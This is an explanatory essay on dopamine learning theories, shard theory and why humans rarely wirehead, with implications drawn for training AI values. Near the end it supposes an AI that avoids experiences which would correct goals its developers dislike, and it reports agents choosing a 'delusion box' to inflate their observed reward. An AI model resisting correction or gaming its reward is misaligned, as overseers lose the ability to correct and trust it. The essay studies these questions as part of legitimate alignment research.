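This can happen if neurons differ in how strongly they respond to good and bad surprises. Suppose a cue brings a reward of 1 or 9 with equal probability. A prediction that moves three times as far after positive errors as after negative ones will settle around 7, and one with the opposite bias will settle around 3. A reward of 5 is then 2 less than one neuron's prediction and 2 more than the other's. Dabney and colleagues found such differences in recordings from mice, where the same reward raised the firing of some dopamine neurons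 and lowered that of others.

### Looking backward from the reward

A more serious challenge came from Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They proposed that animals learn mainly by looking back. When something important happens, the brain checks whether a cue came before it more often than chance would explain. It can then work out a forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

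P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The backward and forward probabilities can be very different. If there are 10 rewards and 16 cues, and 8 of the rewards follow a cue, the backward probability is 80% (8 of 10 rewards) and the forward probability is 50% (8 of 16 cues). In this model, called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth finding.

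Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, in eleven tests for which the two theories predicted different results. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. Under the prediction-error theory, the earliest drops should cause the largest response because they are completely unexpected. Instead, the response grew with experience in every mouse, although the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop.

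In another test, the researchers lengthened the delay between a tone and the sugar water from 3 seconds to 9. The mice soon adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the tone did not shrink, even though a more distant reward should have produced a smaller response. Every mouse still learned the task when the researchers silenced dopamine neurons between the second of two cues and the reward, although standard TD learning predicted that none would.

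Jeong and colleagues concluded that dopamine in this region does not carry the TD error. They conceded that TD learning might still fit the data under some unusual assumption about how mice divide up time, but objected that theorists can make almost any assumption of this kind.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Supporters of TD learning focused their reply on that assumption. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught mice that water followed an odor 75% of the time. One group of mice then also got water at other times, without warning. Another group got the same amount of extra water, but a different odor came before it. In both groups, the chance of water without the original odor rose from 0 to 50%, so the original odor became less informative by the same amount.

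Only the mice that got unannounced water licked less in response to the original odor. Their dopamine response to it also fell sharply, while the other group's fell only a little. TD learning can explain this if the time between trials has a value of its own. The dopamine response to an odor depends on how much the odor improves the animal's prospects. When water may come at any moment, prospects are already fairly good before the odor appears, so the odor improves them less. When another odor signals the extra water, the animal has little reason to expect water before an odor appears, so the original odor still improves its prospects.

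Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 settings of ANCCR, and none reproduced the difference between the groups. They also trained small neural networks on the same odors and rewards, using only the TD error, and the networks developed similar representations of the time between trials. This partly answers the complaint that TD theorists can assume whatever representations they need, because nobody built these by hand.

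Supporters of the backward-looking theory call this conclusion premature in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026). Animals often treat cues that lead to the same reward as equivalent, so the extra odor could have protected the association between the original odor and the reward.

In the same year, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) challenged the simple rule's assumption that each trial corrects a fixed fraction of the error. Some mice heard a tone paired with sugar water every 60 seconds, and others every 600 seconds. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn and the second only 8.8, so both took about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared in about a tenth as many trials in the second group. The rule's α therefore seems to grow in proportion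 to the time between rewards. Theorists can add this scaling to TD learning, but ANCCR already explains it.

Other recent results are also divided. Rat experiments in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* favored a model of causal learning. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* studied mice choosing between two options whose payoffs could switch. It found that the models that best fit the dopamine data were those in which the animal updates its beliefs about which option is currently good.

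The debate between the two theories is unresolved. The lifetime analogy does not depend much on the outcome, since in both theories dopamine helps the brain learn which events lead to reward. The theories differ in how closely their equations for learning in the brain match the ones AI developers use.

### Comparison with the update used on AI models

Those developers often use some version of the one-line update given earlier, known as the policy-gradient rule:

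Δθ = α(R − b)∇θ log π(a | s)

Suppose a policy chooses between two levers, and its only weight, θ, is the logarithm of the odds of pulling the left one. θ starts at 0, so the policy has a 50% chance of pulling the left lever. It pulls the left lever and gets a reward of 1, while the expected reward, b, was 0.4. The last term of the formula is 0.5 here, so with α at 0.2 the weight rises by 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06. The policy will now pull the left lever about 51.5% of the time. If b had been 1, the weight would not have changed.

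The brain's dopamine rule and the policy gradient both compare reward with an expectation and use the difference to strengthen or weaken what came before. This is the main thing the lifetime analogy takes from neuroscience. But the dopamine rule improves a prediction of reward, while the policy gradient changes the probability of an action. Some AI systems do both, using an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates value. Schultz and colleagues suggested that the dopamine signal might likewise improve predictions and influence choices. Many methods for training language models have no critic. Instead, they have the model answer the same question several times and use the average reward as the expectation, b.

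The formulas also assign credit differently. Gradient descent calculates how each weight affected the probability of the action. In the theory of Schultz and colleagues, dopamine neurons broadcast a single number to many brain regions, and each connection changes according to its own recent activity. Neuroscientists have proposed many ways the brain might approximate the gradient, but they have not agreed on one. The policy-gradient formula also does not depend on the time since the last reward, which made a large difference for the mice that Burke and colleagues trained.

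Planning is another difference. A person can imagine a dinner with a difficult relative, feel how it would go, and decline the invitation without any new reward. This requires a model of the world and a way to evaluate imagined futures. For this reason, *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (Byrnes, 2022) compares the brain to an actor-critic system that plans with a world model and has a value function with several dimensions. Language models can also consider options in their written reasoning, but the policy-gradient rule does not require them to. A person also keeps learning from reward throughout life, whereas developers usually freeze a model's weights at release.

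### Is the brain a reinforcement learner at all?

Whether the brain does reinforcement learning depends on how strictly one defines the term. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that actions with satisfying results become more likely in the same situation, and people clearly learn this way some of the time. In computer science textbooks, the term often has a narrower meaning, in which an agent learns to maximize a discounted sum of a single numerical reward, and it is much less clear that the brain does this.

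Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, discuss several doubts about reinforcement learning (RL). One is whether a single number can represent every goal. Mathematicians have shown that it can if a person's preferences satisfy five axioms, but real preferences may break them, for instance when someone cannot compare two options or cares about risk for its own sake. Another doubt is that standard RL does not explain where rewards come from. Competing homeostatic theories start from the body's needs, such as keeping its temperature and water within a safe range, so a drink is good only for an animal that is short of water. RL can account for this by defining reward as a reduction in the shortage, which makes it hard to say whether the theories really disagree.

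Hamidi and Deacon also review proposals that patterns of neural activity copy themselves, vary and compete inside a single brain, in something like natural selection. This would blur the line between the lifetime and evolution analogies, but Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that such mechanisms are hypothetical. Proponents of the lifetime analogy need only Thorndike's broad sense of reinforcement, but they should be more careful when they borrow mathematical results about agents that maximize reward.

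### How much of the brain starts out untrained?

The analogy also depends on how much a newborn's brain already contains. Byrnes argues in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (last revised in 2026) that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that these parts at first produce signals no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through learning. He includes the cortex and striatum (together about 80% of the brain) and the cerebellum (about 10%). He excludes the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which contain the circuits that compute reward.

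Byrnes believes that the genome specifies the brain's learning algorithms, large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, so babies are not blank slates. Learning from scratch can also produce innate behavior. For example, a bird might hatch able to recognize a good song but unable to sing one, then practice until it recognizes its own song as good.

Byrnes offers several kinds of evidence for his hypothesis. Some researchers hold that the brainstem and other deep structures control most of what newborns do, and that the cortex takes over gradually during the first year. Different areas of the cortex also look broadly similar, even though they handle tasks as different as vision and language, which makes sense if they run similar learning algorithms on different inputs. The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, whose exact connections would be very hard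 to specify in something as small as the genome. Byrnes relies most on the hypothesis having helped him explain many other facts about the brain, though this is harder for others to check.

Byrnes's account is not an established result. He finds it hard to tell how many neuroscientists would agree with it, because few of them ask the question in this form. The *Asterisk* article "The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience" praises it, and its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialized training signals. Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby would probably reject Byrnes's account, since they believe that the cortex contains evolved modules. In 2024, Byrnes also lowered his estimate from 96%, because he decided that it had included some structures that do other things besides learning.

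The most detailed criticism is in the comments on Byrnes's essay. One reader pointed out that neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids have been sewn shut since before they could see. Byrnes asked if this was still true without retinal waves, bursts of activity the eye generates by itself during development. The reader replied that blocking the waves badly disrupts the cortex. This partly supports Byrnes, since it suggests that the cortex may be learning from signals the body supplies before birth. But the reader's deeper objection was that brains grow and learn at the same time, so the cortex may never be complete but untrained. An artificial network is in that state just before training starts.

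The share of a person's values that is learned cannot be inferred from a figure for brain volume. The small part of the brain that Byrnes excludes could have a very large influence, because it determines what the rest finds rewarding. But if he is right about the cortex, this influence has a limit. The genome cannot attach a reward directly to the idea of a friend or of justice, because the neurons that will come to represent that idea are not fixed in advance.

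## How could crude rewards produce values such as love of a friend?

If the genome cannot attach a reward to the idea of a friend, people must come to love their friends indirectly. According to Turner and Pope's shard theory, inborn reward circuits respond to simple things such as the taste of sugar, and whatever else a person cares about grows out of what they were thinking and doing when those rewards arrived. On this account, the person ends up with a collection of values, called shards, each tied to particular situations.

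### Assumptions about the brain

Shard theory assumes that the cortex begins life close to random, as in Byrnes's hypothesis. It also assumes that the brain does both reinforcement learning, using reward circuits that the genome specifies, and self-supervised learning, in which it predicts its next sensory input and corrects itself when that input arrives.

Prediction matters because rewards are too rare to teach a baby much on their own, as David Udell (2022) points out in *Shard Theory: An Overview*. Predicting the next moment provides feedback all day and gradually builds a world model, the brain's picture of which objects and people exist and how they behave. Rewards can then strengthen thoughts that use this picture. For example, a baby can learn to look for a juice pouch only after it has a concept of one.

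Pope added some exceptions in his interview on AXRP (2023). The genome fully specifies a few circuits, such as those that keep the heart beating, and probably the one that pulls a hand away from something painful. Babies also tend to look at faces, which affects what they learn about, even though this tendency is neither a reward nor a prediction. Pope also noted that a signal that predicts reward, such as the sound a dog trainer makes before every treat, can become rewarding itself.

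### From a sip of juice to a plan

Turner and Pope's main example is a baby who likes juice. At first the baby moves almost at random, and some juice happens to reach its mouth. The sugar triggers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that were active just before it. One of them might link the sight of a pouch straight ahead to a grabbing movement. The baby is now more likely to grab a pouch straight ahead, but this is little more than a reflex, and it isn't triggered when the pouch is off to one side.

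One day the baby turns its head, sees a pouch of juice, grabs it and drinks. The reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing, so the baby starts to look around for juice. It has also learned from prediction that objects still exist when they are out of sight. If thinking about where the juice might be leads the baby to crawl across the room and find it, the reward strengthens that kind of thinking too.

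Eventually the baby can imagine several things it might do next. The juice shard now makes the baby more likely to choose plans that end in juice, which Turner and Pope call bidding. Other shards bid at the same time, so the baby may waver between the bottle and an interesting adult. By this stage the juice shard responds to juice as the baby's world model represents it, not just to a sweet taste. Turner and Pope add that the shard does not steer the baby toward the reward signal itself.

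Crude rewards can produce such values even if credit assignment is imprecise. Udell suggests a very crude rule in which a reward strengthens every computation that was active in the previous 30 seconds but not just before then. This rule would also strengthen random twitches, but twitches rarely help bring about the next reward, so they gain little over time, while grabbing and searching keep leading to rewards. Because the rule is so indiscriminate, a single reward can strengthen many things that regularly come before it. A baby rewarded by the sugar in a lollipop might come to like bright red disks and the person who hands over the lollipop.

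Friendship would develop in a similar way. In CHAI's example, seeing a friend smile triggers a reward. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. After many such occasions, plans that involve the friend become attractive in themselves.

Reward from a friend's smiles explains fondness for the friend's company better than it explains love. Someone rewarded only by smiles might learn to flatter people, or to avoid friends who are sad. Explaining why a person sits with a dying friend requires other rewards, or a way for concern about the friend's smiles to broaden into concern about the friend's life. Turner and Pope explain this by many overlapping experiences, but they do not specify which ones are enough.

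### How values bargain

In adults, shards may be sophisticated enough to take each other into account. Udell imagines a student who turns down an offer from a top law school, although the money would help with many other goals, out of worry that life there would worsen an unpleasant selfish streak. In Udell's account, the student foresees that years of reward for selfish behavior would strengthen the selfish shard at the expense of the others, and acts while the others are still stronger.

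Bargaining between shards can also fail. A man who wants to stop drinking may stay away from bars for weeks, then see a bottle and drink all night. Udell would say that seeing the bottle activates a shard that was inactive while the man was making his plans.

Udell imagines a person whose shards jointly produce one rule for every situation. The rule has to suit each shard in the situations where that shard is active, but nothing determines what it prescribes in other situations. He compares this to testing a moral theory against one's intuitions, which also agree on familiar cases and give little guidance on strange ones.

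According to Pope, a person's values influence both which options come to mind when planning and how the person ranks them. For example, when asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people first think of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body into the street, although that would also get her out.

### Why the genome cannot point to a friend

In July 2022, Turner compared the genome to developers who want an AI to value trees. The developers could write a program that counts the trees in the AI's world model, but before training begins, they don't know which parts of the network will represent trees, or how. Turner argued that the same problem arises for the genome with a cortex that learns from scratch. Different people's brains represent death in different patterns of neurons, and even the broad area that handles language varies from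 person to person.

He concluded that the genome cannot build a circuit that fires exactly when someone thinks about death and makes that person afraid. The same would apply to detecting thoughts about family, cheating on a partner or another person's higher status. The sense organs are different, because their nerves reach the brain at predictable places. The genome could therefore wire a rough detector for cute faces to signals from the eyes and have it trigger a reward.

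One possible reply is that concepts form in predictable positions relative to each other. The visual cortex detects edges, a neighboring area might combine them into shapes, and the concept of a person might always develop a certain distance further on. Turner answered that people blind from birth have very differently organized brains but still care about others. This is good evidence against a circuit that relies on a fixed location, but it does not rule out other mechanisms.

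Turner first put the chance that evolution had found a way around the problem below 4%. He raised his estimate to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, lowered it to 3% in August 2022, and raised it to 30% in October 2024. The last change followed the invention of gradient routing, a training method that lets developers choose which parts of a network learn from which data. If developers can direct what a network learns about a topic to a chosen region, the genome might be able to do something similar in the cortex, though nobody knows whether it does.

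On AXRP, Pope described a subtler way around the problem. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The experimenters then injected the rats with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer and tried to get salt water from it, even though all their experiences with it had been unpleasant.

Following Byrnes, Pope thinks the genome provides a circuit that predicts salt in the mouth. During the rat's life, this predictor learns which objects in the world model come before salt. When the body runs short of salt, another innate circuit attracts the rat to whatever activates the predictor. The genome doesn't have to specify where the rat's brain will represent the sprayer, because the predictor learns that connection. Pope suggests that similar circuits could detect anger or awe by their typical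 effects on the brain and body.

The rats show that the genome can access a learned concept without relying on a fixed location in the brain. A weaker version of Turner's argument still holds, in which innate influences must work through something a simple circuit can detect or learn to predict. This makes an innate reward for "my friend" unlikely, but it allows innate reactions much more specific than a liking for sugar.

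Even a complicated set of innate rewards could be far simpler than the values it produces. One commenter on Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022), a critique of shard theory, guessed that describing the reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of simplified code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. Miller himself argues that genes influence many values too strongly for shard theory to be right.

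### Why study people first?

Turner and Pope think that AI safety researchers should examine how people acquire values before trying to design values for machines. Turner's example is the long-standing AI safety problem of how to build an AI that fills the world with real diamonds. The AI must not just fool its own cameras, and it must still recognize diamonds after it learns new physics. Some researchers had studied this problem with AIXI-tl, an idealized mathematical model of an intelligent agent.

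Turner objected that nobody had good evidence that the exercise has a neat solution, or that a solution for AIXI-tl would help with a trained neural network. But some people do care about actual diamonds, and they still care after learning that diamonds are made of carbon atoms. Some process in their brains produced this concern, so there must be an explanation for it.

A thought experiment illustrates the same point. Alien scientists worry that any minds they build will care about the wrong things. They then discover a planet of intelligent apes, many of whom care about their children, their friends and even other species. It would be odd for the aliens to go back to their equations without asking how the apes' brains produce this caring.

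One reader defended the formal approach, arguing that new concepts could clearly disrupt a goal that designers had specified in terms of old ones, and that researchers sometimes need a formal model, even an unrealistic one, to think about such a problem. Turner's argument also guarantees only that an explanation of human values exists. That explanation could be long and messy, or depend on features of the brain that developers cannot copy.

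Pope would try to reproduce the process as well as study it. He compares this to copying a painting. A photograph captures the colors more exactly, but a copyist who works in oils also reproduces some of the texture and smell, even without knowing that they matter. Pope thinks human values have important features that nobody has noticed, and that an AI is more likely to share them if it acquires its values in the same way. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, replied that a camera gives much finer control over whatever one can measure. Pope accepted that the analogy fails there, because he sees no working alternative to deep learning that would correspond to the camera.

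### The argument from the best-behaved people

A common objection is that people are a poor model for safe AI because they are often cruel to those with less power. Pope answered that designers could study what makes the kindest people kind and strengthen it, rather than copy the average person. He pointed out that cargo planes stay in the air by the same principles as birds, even though no bird can lift a ton.

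He added a calculation. Selecting the best candidate from a group of n provides this much selection, in bits:

bits = log₂(n)

Choosing the better half of a group is one bit of selection. Ten halvings reduce 1,000 people to about one, so picking the best-behaved person in 1,000 takes only about 10 bits. Pope argued that if the causes of good behavior could not be strengthened, people would differ very little in how well they behave. Since 10 bits of selection makes a large difference, he expects that deliberate engineering could achieve much more.

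For a trait that follows a bell curve, the gains from selection alone would look like this:

| Person selected | Bits of selection | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Best in 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 |
| Best in 1 million | 20 | 4.8 |
| Best in 1 billion | 30 | 6.0 |

Each additional 10 bits brings a smaller improvement, so we can infer little from the number of bits about how much engineering could achieve. The shrinking improvements do not refute Pope, who wants to change the causes of kindness directly instead of sorting through more people.

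Pope's inference from human differences is also doubtful. People's eyesight varies greatly, for example, but the sharpest eyes are close to a limit set by optics and the spacing of cells in the retina. The calculation assumes that we can recognize the best-behaved person, but if we judge by appearances, we might pick the person who is best at seeming kind.

The most serious assumption is that kindness would survive a large increase in power. One critic said that a person who had held absolute power since childhood, and could end any conflict by destroying the other side, would probably not be kind. A defender of Turner and Pope's approach agreed, but noted that parents are far more powerful than their small children and usually love them. Some people also give up meat for the sake of animals that could never repay them. So kindness doesn't always require equal power. But most of these people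 grew up among equals who could punish them for cruelty, and an AI's training might contain nothing similar.

### What the theory leaves out

Shard theory is hard to test. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who condensed the theory into nine claims in December 2022, found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a neural network. The theory also didn't specify how much weight each shard has or how the planner combines their bids. Turner used the example of the obedience experiments, in which people followed cruel orders from a man in a lab coat. He said they obeyed because the situation resembled earlier ones in which they had learned to defer to authority, and that the theory would be in trouble if people became unusually deferential around chihuahuas. But almost any theory of learning predicts that people will defer more in situations that resemble those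 where they learned to defer.

Nor did Turner and Pope provide any mathematics. Chan sketched a toy version in a footnote, in which each shard i has a strength sᵢ and the agent follows its advice with this probability:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

In the formula Chan used, a shard for healthy eating and a shard for candy each win half the time if they are equally strong. If rewards then raise the healthy shard's strength by 2, it wins about 88% of the time. Chan gave this example to show how a shard that keeps its rivals from collecting rewards could come to dominate. The formula doesn't help predict which shards a person will develop.

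Udell acknowledged that the theory also doesn't explain how people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, or how they may realize years later that a decision was bad even though no punishment followed. A reward circuit that relies on simple sensory signals should not improve in this way. Udell thought the theory would probably fail, but he thought its rivals had little support either.

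*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* (2024) compares the theory with psychology and finds that it describes conditioning well. In one experiment it reviews, people earned money for finding circles of certain colors. Those colors later caught their attention quickly, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine. But people also learn by imitating each other and absorbing ideas from their culture, and most of the ideas behind their long-term plans probably come from these sources.

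The review mainly criticizes shard theory for neglecting top-down control, in which conscious goals direct attention and behavior. For example, a person may reach for a carton of juice, remember that it belongs to a coworker, and stop. Shard theory can account for this, since a shard for being considerate could outweigh the one for juice, but it does not explain when deliberation will win. The review points out that nobody would need to diet if the desire to be healthy always beat the desire for candy, but the desire to be healthy would also be expected to lose sometimes if the two desires were bargaining shards.

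The review also doubts that values depend mainly on experience and only slightly on the structure of the brain, because a dog that had all of a person's experiences would still have a dog's values. This is a good point about innate differences in general, but dogs differ from people in both reward circuits and brain structure, so the example does not show which of the two matters.

Seth Herd, who spent 23 years in computational cognitive neuroscience, agreed with the review. He thought Turner and Pope were right about how simple RL networks learn but wrong about people, because people choose explicit goals through a separate process of conscious control. He also argued that predictions tied to one impulse cannot stay hidden from competing impulses, because complex predictions pass through consciousness. Herd expects advanced AI to need explicit goals too, so he does not think the behavior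 of current systems shows that later ones will be easy to control.

Another reader complained that most of what is true in shard theory was already in earlier work on predictive processing and on minds with many parts. Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain* had already described a similar process in lampreys, a jawless fish. Separate regions of the lamprey's brain send competing "bids" for actions such as fleeing or mating to the striatum, which lets the strongest one through. The resemblance makes the idea of bidding more plausible, but it also suggests that Turner and Pope's more distinctive claim is that the bids come from past rewards.

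### Experiments since 2022

Turner applied the theory to the diamond exercise in October 2022. He proposed first making sure an AI had the concept of a diamond, then rewarding it in situations that would build a diamond shard. Nate Soares replied that this would produce an unintelligent robot that moves toward diamonds, because an AI trained only on diamonds would never learn to reason generally.

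Turner later wrote that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material. He turned to experiments partly because he had not yet confirmed his basic suspicion that real networks develop several influences that depend on the situation. In 2023, he, Udell and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout of the maze.

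The researchers found 11 channels inside the network that tracked the location of the cheese. They could partly control where the mouse went by changing the activity in these channels, without retraining the network. This is good evidence that RL can give one network several competing goals, with the situation affecting which one wins. However, the network was tiny and did not learn a world model from text or video, so the result is weak evidence about how love or friendship could develop.

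Other evidence suggests that training outcomes may be hard to predict. Chan cited small networks that learned the same arithmetic task from the same data, but with different random starting points and different resulting internal methods. The networks differed in how they calculated rather than in their values, but these differences cast doubt on whether developers could reliably produce a chosen value by choosing the rewards.

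Forum posts were still linking to Udell's overview in March 2026. Udell had proposed a demanding test of the theory, which was to predict before training what specific values a learner will acquire from a given schedule of rewards. The maze study examined a network that other researchers had already trained, so it did not attempt this test.

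## Why do most people not seek direct stimulation of their reward circuits?

Most people never try cocaine, although it acts on the brain's dopamine system within minutes, and hardly anyone asks for an electrode deep in the brain, although surgeons know how to place one. If people wanted reward for its own sake, such direct stimulation, called wireheading, should be popular. Turner and Byrnes attribute its unpopularity to the order in which people acquire their values. By the time someone understands what the drug or the electrode would do, they already care about other things and judge the option by those values.

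### Learning from reward without wanting it

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. Because none of these thoughts was about reward, the person becomes more likely to go out for pizza with friends, but no more interested in reward itself. Turner accepts that a person could become a reward optimizer if they were repeatedly rewarded after thinking about how the pizza would activate their reward circuits.

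Turner argues that a learner wouldn't think about reward from the start, using the example of a robot that earns reward for putting trash away in a blue room. Nobody expects the robot to end up wanting blue walls, and he sees no better reason to expect it to want reward. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because reward accompanies every successful action in every room, while the walls are blue in only one. Turner partly concedes this when he notes that training on very different tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, could strengthen any thoughts about reward that the tasks have in common.

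People eventually learn that they have reward circuits. Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, explains why this knowledge need not make them want to stimulate those circuits directly. A child learns early that candy brings a certain reward. Years later, the same person reads that candy causes certain signals in the brain. The signals predict the reward as well as the candy does, but the brain already expects the reward, so no prediction error attaches value to the new idea. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers", and it resembles blocking in rats. He adds that credit may go mainly to whatever comes slightly before a reward, which favors the candy over the reward signal.

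Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a wish for more reward if all else is equal, from a strong one, in which reward is all that matters. He thinks nearly everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one. In his view, the strong drive is easy to avoid because credit assignment has to attach some value to something other than reward just once.

Turner also believes that people care about reward, though less than about other things. In a footnote, he guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. This is awkward for him because his definition of a reward optimizer uses almost the same choice. He notes that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are probably different. Even so, he can claim only that reward is rarely people's main aim, not that they never choose it.

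### Judging a plan by current values

Turner added a note in 2023 limiting his essay to simple methods that adjust a policy directly. People plan ahead, so the human case depends more on Byrnes's account of planning. It can be compared with the rule for an agent that really does maximize reward:

Reward maximizer: choose the plan with the highest E[reward | plan]

Byrnes's account of people: choose the plan with the highest V_now(plan)

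E[reward | plan] is the reward the agent predicts the plan will bring. V_now is the current value function, before the plan has had any effect on it. The two rules usually agree, because past rewards trained the value function, but they can disagree about something the person has never tried.

Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is sure it would give him intense feelings, but he finds the thought of taking it mostly neutral. Reading about the drug changed his beliefs but had little effect on his desires. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), he applies the same idea to an imaginary woman named Carol. To predict whether she will take cocaine, he would ask whether the thought of taking it appeals to her when it comes to mind. This is a separate question from whether the drug would bring her reward or whether she expects it to.

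A hypothetical dog owner is choosing between a walk with the dog and a new drug. This example uses made-up numbers and the learning rule from earlier, with a learning rate, α, of 0.5.

| | Walk the dog | Take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Value now | 6 | −4 |
| Reward it would bring | 6 | 20 |
| Value after one forced dose | 6 | 8 |

A reward maximizer would take the drug because its reward of 20 exceeds the walk's 6. The dog owner goes for a walk instead, even if a pharmacologist has explained that the drug's reward would be 20, because the owner values the drug at −4. That value is negative because the owner associates the drug with consequences they already dislike, such as a neglected dog.

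Suppose somebody forces the owner to take one dose. The prediction error is 20 − (−4) = 24, and half of that moves the drug's value from −4 to 8. The next day the owner prefers the drug. A second dose would raise its value to 14 and a third to 17. The facts about the drug and the owner's fondness for the dog are the same as before. Only the drug's value has changed, and that happened after the first dose, too late to affect the choice of whether to take it.

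This is also Turner's explanation of why people usually don't wirehead. Someone who cares about dogs can foresee that wireheading would make them care less about dogs, and they object to that now. Most goals would give an intelligent planner a similar reason to refuse, since a planner that stops wanting something will stop working toward it.

A true reward maximizer would behave very differently from most people. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) discusses a 2011 result by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who showed that their reinforcement learning agents would choose to use a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent increase the reward it observes. But these agents plan to maximize observed reward by definition, so the result doesn't show whether learning from reward produces such agents.

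### Avoiding the first dose

Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner explains how this works for value iteration, which keeps a table of estimated values for every state the agent could be in. Each round of updates passes value back from a state to the states that lead to it. If cocaine is available on the other side of the world and brings an enormous reward, its value spreads backward step by step until it reaches the agent's current location, and the agent then sets off to get it.

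Such proofs assume that the algorithm has information about every option, either because someone supplied it or because the agent has tried every option often enough. A real agent cannot try every action even once, because some actions, such as stepping off a cliff, would kill it. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to agents in the real world, and that nothing forces a person's learning process to discover drugs.

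Random exploration could still lead to the first dose. Suppose the dog owner had a 1% chance each day of trying the drug on a whim. The probability of at least one dose within a year would be:

1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.97

The chance would pass 50% after 69 days. Even a daily chance of 1 in 10,000 would add up to about 84% over 50 years. Since one dose is enough to reverse the preference in this example, general caution when exploring would not protect the owner for a lifetime, and the owner has to avoid this particular drug on purpose.

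People can avoid a reward because they know in advance how it would change their desires. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". For example, he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. Turner recommends keeping a reward button away from an AI until it understands what pressing the button would do to it, just as parents should keep cocaine away from small children, who can't yet exercise this kind of foresight.

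The same behavior could protect bad goals, since an AI that wanted something its developers disliked might avoid the experiences that would correct it. Byrnes points out that deliberate avoidance is always good by the agent's own standards, but developers will approve only if they like the goals it preserves. Human resistance to drugs therefore gives some reason to expect that learned goals can last, but not that they will be good.

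### Do people just lack a good button?

People might refuse to wirehead because nobody offers a safe and reliable way to do it. Brain surgery is dangerous, and illegal drugs vary in strength and can lead to prison. A commenter on Turner's essay noted that some people travel abroad for easier access to drugs, but thought delicious food was a better example because it is legal, socially acceptable and widely available. Another commenter called obesity the first real-life example of wireheading, at least in a weak sense.

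Turner accepted food as slight evidence for reward optimization, but replied that the vast majority of people do not organize their lives around food. Food is a poor test because eating becomes less rewarding as a person gets full. A better test would be a harmless button that stayed rewarding however often it was pressed. If lack of access is the main reason people don't stimulate their reward circuits directly, nearly everyone would press it. Turner and Byrnes would expect many people to refuse, at least until they had tried it. Nobody has run this experiment on the general public, though the history of addictive drugs gives partial evidence.

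People may also refuse a drug because of the harm it would do them later. Suppose the drug brings a reward of 20 today and then a loss of 1 on each of the next 60 days. The total is −40, so a reward maximizer who planned that far ahead would refuse it too. Ordinary refusals of dangerous drugs are therefore weak evidence for Byrnes's account. Stronger evidence would come from cases in which people refuse a drug that has no later harms.

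Byrnes imagines a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is halfway through a years-long disarmament project. Someone offers him a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He refuses, even though the workshop might well increase his lifetime reward, because he wants the project to succeed and the workshop would destroy his motivation.

Byrnes gives the example of a mathematician who hopes to prove a famous conjecture. He expects the mathematician to refuse both a pill that creates a false memory of success and one that only produces the same good feeling, as cocaine might. But he thinks the mathematician would gladly take a pill that led to a real discovery about another important problem and real admiration for it. This suggests that the mathematician wants to understand things and to be admired. Those desires are much closer to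 innate drives than the desire to prove one theorem is, but they are still not desires for a signal in the brain.

These predictions are about imaginary people, so they are weak evidence. A real example is how people feel about changes in their own preferences. In his 2021 essay, Byrnes writes that he would not mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. A reward maximizer would have no reason to prefer one change to the other if it expected the same total reward after either. Many parents would share his reaction, and neither the price of drugs nor the risk of surgery explains it.

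### Did evolution fix what people care about?

Evolution may have selected directly for resistance to wireheading. Reducing Suffering's *How likely is wireheading* notes that addicts who care more about their next dose than about food or sex are less likely to pass on their genes. It gives no confident answer on whether wireheading is rare only because selection removed the creatures that did it, but suggests that wireheading may be uncommon even among newly created agents.

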